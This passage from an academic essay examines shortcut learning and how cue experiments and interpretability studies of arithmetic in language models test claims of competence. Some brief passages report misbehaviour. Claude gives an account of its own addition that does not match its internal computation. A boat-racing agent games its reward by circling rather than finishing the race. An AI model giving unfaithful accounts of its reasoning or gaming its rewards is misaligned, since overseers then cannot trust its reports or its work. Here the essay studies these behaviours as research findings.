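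Robotics provides evidence of a similar failure in data that nobody designed as a test. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million recordings from separate collections. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from a different collection. In smaller experiments with planted camera angles, Xing and colleagues showed how separate collections can produce such errors, but they did not identify which features the three models were using.

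Language models pose a further problem because outsiders often do not know what data they were trained on. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, a model with public training data, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, 93% when antonyms replaced key words, and 40% in a pattern from another subject area. The team then tested models as released. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy on reworded prompts was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones.

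Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they cannot confirm that the model trained on those patterns. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, so any model sensitive to wording would probably do worse with other wordings. A drop in performance therefore gives only a reason to look for a cue in GPT-4o, even though it reveals a planted one in OLMo-2.

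## Arithmetic in language models: many simple rules or one method

In the experiments with planted cues, the deflationary explanation named one feature of the input, such as a source label. For arithmetic, it is a long list. When a language model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158, the competence explanation is that it subtracts. The model could instead have memorised the answer or combined many partial clues, none of which amounts to subtraction. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing the activity inside models while they calculate. The partial-clues explanation is lower than the competence explanation but longer, like the explanation that a driver has memorised a list of turns for every street closure.

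### Thousands of neurons with a rule each

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B. On problems with two numbers from 0 to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions, ignoring remainders.

The researchers first used a method called activation patching to find the parts of the model involved in arithmetic. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored its internal activity. Then they ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one part's activity with what they had stored for that part. If 158 became less probable or 38 more probable, that part was involved in the calculation. They found that a few parts copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where the model's later layers worked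 out the answer. Together, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

Those later layers consist of neurons, units that respond to certain inputs by raising or lowering the scores of possible outputs. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough for the model to calculate correctly. These sets of about 3,200 neurons overlapped only partially between operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted which pairs of numbers activated each neuron and found several kinds of rule.

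| Kind of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result of an addition has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | A number is subtracted from itself |
| Several results | The result of a division is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

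For 226 − 68, the range neuron in the table raises the scores of 31 numbers, including 158. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, although each neuron also raises the scores of other numbers. In the model, many more neurons contribute, and each adds only a little to the score.

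A program then compared every neuron with a large set of candidate rules. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule picked out at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, so a match means that the rule roughly describes when the neuron is active.

### Switching the rules off

To test whether the rules produced the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and usually fell less on other problems. The model still got most answers right because each answer depends on several rules, and because some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule.

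In another test, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to a problem and switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In the model Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is strong evidence for the rules, because the researchers used only the rules to choose the neurons.

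The rules explain errors less well. Problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. Someone who knew the rules but not the strength of each neuron could not predict which problems the model would get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

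### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models represent numbers. They studied three models, mainly an older one called GPT-J, on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that GPT-J represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. On the 10-step circle, 36 is in the same place as 6, 16 and 26. They call the line and circles together a helix.

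A model that represents numbers as points on circles can add them by adding their angles, as someone adds hours on a clock face. The table shows this for 36 + 59.

| Steps in the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | What it indicates about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
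| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The 100-step circle and the line would be enough for a perfectly precise model. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the 2-step circle, 94 and 96 are both opposite 95, which helps tell them apart from 95. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same benefit in small networks trained on clock-like addition, where a single circle also gives high scores to the correct answer's neighbours.

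Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a problem and then restoring the internal activity from the original number. Restoring all the activity at that position raised the original answer's score by 8.34. Restoring only a fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. Removing only the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position.

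Kantamneni and Tegmark then kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and held the rest at their average activity. GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula based on the line and the circles, about 75% of that performance remained, so the rotation account leaves a substantial part of what these neurons do unexplained. They also could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles. In Llama 3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less effect, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

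Rotation helps explain GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that are 10 apart coincide on three of the four circles, so a model that adds by rotation could easily confuse them. Failing to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits required carrying.

### A rough sum and a last digit

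*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The study used a substitute model that approximately reproduces Claude's activity using units called features, which are easier to interpret. The features formed two paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

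Anthropic's researchers checked the paths by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. Only the last digit of the answer changed, which suggests that the paths are at least partly separate.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped Claude predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

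When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it does not match the two paths. Like the agents' reasons for calling tools, Claude's explanation is poor evidence of what produced the answer.

The tracing shows that such paths exist, but not how much of Claude's arithmetic they explain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even their successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

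### Comparing height and length

"It adds" correctly predicts 97% of Llama3-8B's answers to the 90,601 possible additions of numbers from 0 to 300, leaving about 2,700 exceptions. The bag-of-heuristics explanation has to list 3,200 neurons for addition alone, with the rule each one follows, how strongly it responds and which results it makes more likely. This explanation is lower because each neuron only reacts to a pattern, but it is much longer. Someone could shorten it to "it combines many rules about ranges and remainders", but that summary, like the unnamed cues of the medical classifiers, doesn't predict any particular answer.

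The list is also not quite as low as it looks, because its rules include some of the ability that the explanation was meant to avoid. A neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 needs information about both numbers that is equivalent to a rough subtraction.

Rotation is a higher explanation because it credits the model with a general operation on numbers. Its outline is short, but the detailed version is long. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 across the 4,587 neurons. Anthropic's account is intermediate in length, with two paths and a memorised table of one-digit sums, though a complete version would also have to list the features that represent rough size.

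Much of the difference in length therefore comes from the level of detail. A list of the switches in a pocket calculator would be very long, and each switch responds to only a few electrical signals. The list would still explain how the calculator adds, and it would not be evidence that the calculator cannot add.

### Rivals or two levels of description?

Researchers have often treated the two accounts as rivals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still contrasts collections of heuristic neurons with a single coherent algorithm. Yet a neuron that is active whenever a sum is even fits both accounts, because it follows a remainder rule and also marks one side of the 2-step circle. The accounts differ on how the neurons work together. Rotation requires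 neurons with the same period to form an organised group, but there is no reason to expect such a group if the rules are unrelated.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such groups in Llama 3.1-8B, the model that had fitted the rotation account least well. For example, when asked which month is six months after August, the model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February, although it could have used a circle with 12 steps. To check this, the researchers copied part of the internal activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answered February. Across such tests, it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answered these questions correctly. Copying in the other direction made it give the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as matches.

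They traced the adding step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' contributions added up as vectors, and the total pointed to the sum's position on a circle with that group's period. Two of the neurons distinguished odd sums from even ones. Switching off just those two moved some of the probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

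These results suggest that this model adds by an organised method whose parts look like separate rules when examined one at a time. The 28 neurons are only part of the method, since other layers supply the numbers and turn the result into words. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons with longer periods, because most of the remaining errors came from problems where both numbers were large.

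Studies of simpler networks support the same conclusion. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks that learned only clock-like addition all used an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number that is odd and a multiple of 5 must end in 5. Earlier researchers had interpreted differences between the networks' neurons as different algorithms.

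The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call Claude's two paths a "coalitional computation". Neither path can find the answer alone, so both are parts of one calculation. This description fits the evidence for addition better than describing it as either many simple rules or one method.

It is less clear that the same holds for the other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four, but nobody has found a comparable organisation for multiplication or division. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, restoring the helix had only 66% of the effect of restoring all the activity, and a general statistical summary did better. Even for addition, some features in Claude respond to sums that begin with a particular digit, which circles do not describe well. A model may also use both heuristics and exact calculation, as *Language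 Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests for comparing measurements.

### Why these rules work on unseen sums

The horse classifier's source tag was correlated with horses only because of how the pictures were collected, whereas the rules for arithmetic hold for all numbers. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so a model that has learned this from some sums can apply it to sums it has never seen. The last digits are therefore not a spurious cue, although each rule uses only part of the information in the problem.

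In addition problems, an investigator cannot separate the cue from the answer, because the rule about last digits is correct for every sum. Changing 59 to 58 changes both the last digit that the model uses and the last digit of the correct sum. In the earlier cases, the two can be separated. Cutting out the source tag still leaves a picture of a horse, and swapping two nouns changes the correct label but leaves the word overlap intact.

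Investigators can still switch off the neurons that carry out a rule, but this damages the model, whereas removing a cue from the input tests whether the model can do the task without it. Accuracy would collapse whether the neurons detected a spurious cue or performed a genuine calculation. The fall from 95% to 24% in the months study therefore shows that the 28 neurons matter for addition, but it is not evidence against the model's ability to add.

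Even correct rules may not be enough for longer numbers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, add three ten-digit numbers. There are more than 10²⁹ such problems, so almost none of them can have appeared in its training data. The model writes the sum from left to right, so it must compute the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, so the model should carry 1.

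Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity varied smoothly with this quantity, as if it estimated 1.51 and then rounded down. Errors were most common when the quantity was close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, a slight overestimate makes the model carry 1 instead of 0, and the digit it writes is one too high. So "it adds" has exceptions here too, but we can account for many of them without listing each sum, by noting that the model tends to err when a carry is close to the threshold.

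## How to tell whether one cue explains the behaviour

An investigator cannot take the last digits out of a sum and still have the same sum. In most of the other cases, researchers could separate the suspected cue from the right answer, and their experiments suggest a general procedure:

1. Name the cue before testing it (lowness and length).
2. Remove it (lowness).
3. Add it where it does not belong (lowness).
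4. Test it alone (length).
5. Measure residual performance (length).
6. Check that the cue predicts the errors as well as the successes (lowness and length).
7. Ask whether the competence explanation can fit the results equally well without borrowing the cue (length).

Experiments cannot change which explanation is lower, because that ranking depends on the processes the explanations describe. A step is relevant to lowness if it helps show whether the lower process produces the behaviour. It is relevant to length if it affects how much an explanation has to state, including its exceptions.

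### The reasons for the steps

An investigator who has not named a cue can explain almost any result by pointing to some feature of the input. Naming the cue specifies which process the explanation attributes to the system and how long its rule must be. It also makes the explanation possible to refute. For example, a model that relied on the word "not" wherever it could would score at most 63% on the argument comprehension test, so that cue alone cannot explain BERT's score of 77%. An attribution map or a partial-input test may suggest a cue, but the investigator should then test it on inputs that were not used to find it.

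Removing the cue shows whether the system uses it, because a cue can be present in the data and highlighted on a heatmap without affecting the answers. Removing it might also change the answers by damaging the input, so the test needs a control, such as the neural network whose output hardly changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the source tag.

Damaging an input can lower a score, but it is unlikely to push answers towards one particular class. Adding the cue to the wrong input therefore gives stronger evidence, as when the tag made the classifier label a picture of a car as a horse. This test needs a control too. Yang and colleagues trained a model with answer tags as the cue, and adding the tags to school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. A model trained without the cue scored 89.2% with or without the tags, so the tags themselves did not make the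 problems harder. HANS and the mirrored argument set also pair the cue with the wrong answer, by leaving the cue in place and changing the right answer.

Testing the cue alone sets a limit on how much it could explain. Ranking X-rays only by hospital scored 86.1 on the mixture of two hospitals, while choosing warrants only by "not" scored 51.5%, barely above guessing. The test works best when the system under investigation is itself given only the cue, because a second model trained on the cue can show only that the cue is available. High scores on partial input are also weak evidence for a low explanation, since some language models inferred the question from the answer options alone.

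Whatever a system still gets right without the cue's help is something the cue explanation has to list as an exception. A rough measure for comparing cases is the share of the system's advantage over guessing that remains:

share kept = (score without the cue's help − chance) / (ordinary score − chance)

BERT's best runs on argument comprehension kept 11% of their advantage on the mirrored set. The pneumonia network kept 54% within one hospital and 71% within the other, and the classifiers trained on cat and dog pictures with a useful watermark kept 86% on unmarked ones. Residual performance shows that the first cue is not the whole explanation, but it does not prove that the system has the ability, because it may come from a second cue.

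A system's successes often fit both explanations, so the errors have to separate them. If there are only two possible answers and an explanation gets a share *p* of them wrong, then recording the exceptions takes about

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per answer. For 1,000 of BERT's answers to HANS, this comes to about 370 bits if the explanation is word overlap and 990 if it is competence. For GPT-4o the order reverses, with at least 900 bits for overlap and about 680 for competence. These differences are far larger than any difference in the length of the rules themselves. Errors also bear on lowness, because a system that makes the particular mistakes the cue would produce is probably using it.

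The last step is needed because any explanation can fit any results if its defenders may keep adding exceptions. For example, the claim that the source label made the search agent misjudge what it needed fits only because it includes the label explanation. By contrast, "it adds" predicts 97% of Llama3-8B's additions without using any of the small rules. A cue explanation can also take in part of a rival explanation, as the tag explanation does if its defenders extend it to include seeing a horse with a rider.

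### The cases compared

In the table, "shown" means the result favoured the cue explanation. "Partly" means it did so only for some inputs or in a few examples, or that the evidence was indirect. "No" means the result went against it. The residual performance column records whether little performance remained without the cue, and the last column shows whether the competence explanation also has to rely on the cue.

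| System | Cue named | Removed | Added | Alone | Little remained | Errors predicted | Competence must borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier | Source tag | Shown | Shown | Not tested | No | Partly | Partly |
| Digit networks with few examples | Colour | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly | Not tested | Shown |
| BERT on HANS | Complete word overlap | Not tested | Shown | Not tested | Shown | Shown | Shown |
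| Inference models on SNLI | Wording of the hypothesis | Partly | Partly | Shown | No | Partly | No |
| BERT on argument comprehension | "Not" and other words, never fully listed | Not tested | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly | Shown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with answer options only | Odd one out, in one question | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-5.1 on image questions | None, only the text as a whole | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
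| Pneumonia network | Hospital | Shown | Not tested | Shown | No | Not tested | Partly |
| COVID-19 networks | Side markers, shoulder position and others | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
| Chest X-ray networks with the lungs hidden | None, only the rest of the picture | Not tested | Not tested | Shown | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
| Knee X-ray networks | None that accounts for the scores | No | Not tested | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |
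| Dysarthria classifiers | Loudness | No | Not tested | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Truck classifier built on CLIP | Text in the picture | Not tested | Shown | Not tested | No | Not tested | No |
| Search agent | Source label | Shown | Shown | Not tested | Shown | Partly | Shown |
| π0 robot choosing a bowl | Camera angle | Not tested | Shown | Not tested | Shown | Shown | Shown |
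| Llama3-8B on addition | Thousands of small rules | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No | No |

No row is complete. The rows for the search agent, the robot and BERT on HANS come closest, and most of their gaps would be easy to fill. For instance, someone could give the search agent a source label followed by a meaningless string, or show the horse classifier a tag on a plain grey background.

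Several medical rows have gaps because nobody has named a specific cue to remove or insert. The gaps for addition will probably remain, because the rules of addition hold for every sum.

### Is reading a tag lower than recognising a horse?

The horse classifier used the same calculation whether it was responding to a tag or a horse, so someone could object that both explanations credit it with the same visual pattern detection. On this view, the tag explanation is deflationary only because tags are irrelevant to the task.

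Researchers' definitions of shortcuts support this objection. Yang and colleagues count a tool call as spurious if a cue makes it much more likely than the problem warrants and the call does not improve the chance of a correct answer. Neither condition concerns how sophisticated the processing is. The usual ranking of psychological processes does not help much either, because it does not distinguish one visual detector from another.

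A process can still be low when the cue it uses is relevant to the task. Suppose an archivist wants to sort the photographs by source. Reading the tag is now the intended solution and recognising horses is irrelevant, but the processing has not changed. The tag is nearly the same pattern in nearly the same place each time, whereas horses vary in pose, size, colour and viewpoint, so a system that recognises them has to respond in the same way to pictures that share few patches. In this sense, reading the tag is less sophisticated than recognising horses for either task. Detecting a fixed pattern probably also takes less computation and less experience, which would make it simpler by two of the nine definitions of simplicity that Voudouris lists.

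This argument has to be made separately for each cue. It works well for a source tag or the colour of a digit. It is less clear when the cue is the hospital an X-ray came from, which networks could recognise from most regions of the image, and it fails for a model that reconstructs a missing question. In such cases, the objection that the process is only less relevant to the task may be right.

Whether a cue is relevant can also be disputed. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) discusses adversarial examples, which include pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers found that networks trained only on such pictures did well on ordinary new ones. Networks did worse on ordinary pictures when researchers stripped the training pictures of the features that made networks vulnerable to these alterations. Some features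 that look like noise to people are therefore reliable signs of what a picture shows. An investigator should not call a cue spurious just because a person would not use it.

### People use shortcuts too

Buckner's main charge is that critics hold neural networks to standards that people fail to meet, a bias Buckner calls anthropofabulation. It combines the assumption that only human-like performance counts with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. Animal researchers made a similar mistake when they tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and compared the results.

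In one of Buckner's examples, a network that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to steer in tight circles and collect bonuses without ever finishing the race. Critics took such behaviour as a sign that networks do not understand their tasks. But some human players of *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues because this earned them experience points. The usual conclusion is that the game's designers set the rewards badly, not that these players misunderstood the game.

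People are also unreliable when they explain their own reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, a person chooses between options and is then given one they did not choose. Most people readily justify the choice they never made. Claude's inaccurate account of how it added two numbers therefore does not set it apart from people.

Buckner is right that people use shortcuts too. But the procedure compares two explanations of one system's behaviour, so it doesn't need people as a standard. If a human player spends twelve hours on statues, the points explain that well too. Finding the same kind of cause in people means that the cue explanation also applies to them, which is no reason to reject it for the machine.

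A human standard does matter when someone claims that a machine matches or falls short of people, and then both should take the same test. On HANS, for instance, online workers did not make BERT's one-sided errors. However, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that an examination can be a valid test for people but not for machines, which may pass it through memorisation or shortcuts. A medical licensing examination is one example.

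Buckner also warns against saying that a system lacks "real" or "genuine" learning. Critics can redefine such words whenever a machine meets the previous standard. Researchers can avoid this by naming the competence in advance, as precisely as they name the cue. For example, a test can support or refute the claim that a system can tell who did what to whom in an unfamiliar sentence, but not the claim that it "really understands".

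### What a failure shows about an ability

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that large language models have no mental states or abilities. One of these, which it calls the robustness strategy, assumes that a model with an ability should do well on every kind of task for which the ability is enough. If the model fails on one of them, we should be less confident that it has the ability. In the paper's analogy, a student does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, and the tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers.

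Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence, but they think people infer too much from them. A failure may have some other cause. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception.

People who have an ability also fail in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". In the original, the father has died and the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother when given a version in which the mother had died.

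The paper adds that it is unclear how different a new question must be from the training data before success on it counts as evidence of an ability. It is also unclear which human patterns of error are part of an ability and which merely accompany it. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) complains that researchers studying language models infer a lack of competence from bad performance but do not infer competence from good performance.

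These points count strongly against an argument based on failure alone. A cue intervention gives more information because it tests a prediction about the direction of the change. The procedure would also classify the riddle result as a cue effect, since familiar wording seems to determine the answer. That would explain the models' answers to this riddle, but not how they reason about unfamiliar ones. The procedure can also support the conclusion that a model has the ability, as it does for inference models on SNLI and for GPT-4o on HANS.

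Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for explaining away an apparent ability. The proposed explanation must compete with the explanation by ability, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two. "It only predicts the next word" often fails the first condition. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, and a model could learn arithmetic to do it. A list of the neurons that Llama3-8B uses for addition need not compete with "it adds" either. Explaining the behaviour by the source label does compete with explaining it by a judgement that a search was necessary, because only the label explanation predicts different behaviour on two copies of the same problem with different labels.

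On the second condition, they argue that parsimony decides between explanations only if everything else is equal. An explanation that assumes less may also predict less. "It only predicts the next word" is compatible with every possible output, so it cannot predict any particular one. Their argument is about parsimony measured by counting what an explanation postulates. Length, as measured here, already increases when an explanation predicts nothing.

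They conclude that neither failures nor facts about training rule out mental states in language models altogether. They tentatively defend attributing undemanding states such as beliefs, but urge more caution about consciousness. Cue experiments do not address whether models have mental states. The HANS result shows only that BERT followed word overlap when it answered those sentence pairs.

### Having both the cue and the ability

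A system can use a cue and still have the ability being tested. The pneumonia network relied on the hospital as a cue, yet it scored highest of the three networks at hospitals that were not in its training data. The cat and dog classifiers used the watermark but still did well without it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such mixtures. Marty and colleagues describe the best possible predictor for pictures that come from several groups, such as the two groups of coloured digits:

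*P*(label | picture) = Σ *P*(label | picture, group) × *P*(group | picture)

The sum runs over the groups. This predictor uses the digit's shape, its colour and anything else that helps to identify the group. If the picture contains no clue to the group, the predictor must rely on how common each group is. Training only to reduce errors does not favour dropping a useful cue once the learner has the ability, unless the ability makes the cue redundant.

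Results from the search agent suggest a closer connection between capability and shortcuts. When Yang and colleagues added the source label and similar cues to mathematics problems, the cues had almost no effect on how often the model ran Python code. This fits their suggestion that a model comes to rely on a cue only if it is learning to use the tool well. If that is true more generally, becoming more capable could make a model more likely to learn some shortcuts.

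Finding a cue weakens the evidence from earlier successes. Before anyone noticed the source tag, each tagged horse picture that the classifier labelled correctly seemed to be evidence that it could recognise horses. Afterwards, those successes were no longer good evidence for that ability, though they were not evidence against it either. To find out whether the classifier can recognise horses, the investigator has to test it on pictures where the tag cannot help.

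A test in which the cue points to a wrong answer shows whether the system follows the cue, but a system that always does so may still be able to find the right answer when the cue is absent. The networks that Park and colleagues trained with fully reliable textures got none of the conflicting pictures right, but that result doesn't show how they would have done on pictures with no texture added. The cat and dog classifiers scored 79 when the watermark was uninformative and 86 when it was absent, so the first score alone would have understated what they had learned.

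Some abilities appear only after a little further training, as BERT's did with the swapped pairs in HANS. Showing that a cue produced certain answers is therefore much easier than showing that the system could not have produced them another way.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Fitzpatrick wants psychologists to abandon Morgan's canon, and distinguishes four versions of it. The prohibitive version bans all explanations that attribute mental states to animals. Under the conservative version, researchers should accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. Under the restraining version, they need only avoid accepting a higher explanation while a lower one still fits. The cautionary version is just a reminder of past mistakes. The canon that Geirhos and colleagues proposed for machine learning resembles the restraining version.

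Under Fitzpatrick's replacement, Evidentialism, a researcher should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. This rules out what Fitzpatrick calls "armchair denialism", which is rejecting a higher explanation just because one can think of a possible lower one. Karl von Frisch spent decades gathering evidence that honeybees dance to tell each other where food is, even though they might merely have been following the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would have missed the discovery if he had accepted this lower explanation.

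Consistent with Fitzpatrick's view, none of the steps in this procedure favours an explanation for being lower, and being lower is no reason to keep an explanation that fails them. Thinking about lower processes is still useful before testing, because researchers have to suspect a cue before they can remove it. For example, researchers used PASCAL VOC for years without noticing the source tags.

Voudouris argues that simplicity can help psychologists think of hypotheses but should not decide between them. In a survey of 220 comparative psychologists, about half said that Morgan's canon, or the related distinction between associative and cognitive processes, was useful for designing control experiments. Voudouris suggests that looking for simpler alternatives makes the search for hypotheses manageable, because there is usually a simplest possible process, such as a fixed innate response, but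 no obvious limit to how complicated a process can be.

The length of an explanation is harder to leave out of the comparison. However many experiments an investigator runs, someone can revise the losing explanation to fit them all, as with the search agent that supposedly misjudged what it needed. Experiments cannot rule out the revised version, because it makes the same predictions as the cue explanation, but its extra length counts against it because it adds no predictions.

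Fitzpatrick might reply that counting exceptions is only another way of following the evidence. He is sympathetic to Sober's view that when simplicity seems to play a legitimate part in science, the justification usually comes from something else. Here it comes from prediction, because an exception added after a result does not help predict the system's response to the next input. This reply seems right, so counting exceptions does not support a general preference for short theories.

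Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation. Voudouris describes two computer models of how crows and their relatives store food. One replays memories of earlier visits to a hiding place, while the other only strengthens or weakens preferences for hiding places. Both can account for the results of 28 experiments. Under the conservative version of the canon, we should accept the second model. An evidentialist would wait for an experiment where the models predict different results, which is the better approach if we want to know what the birds are doing.
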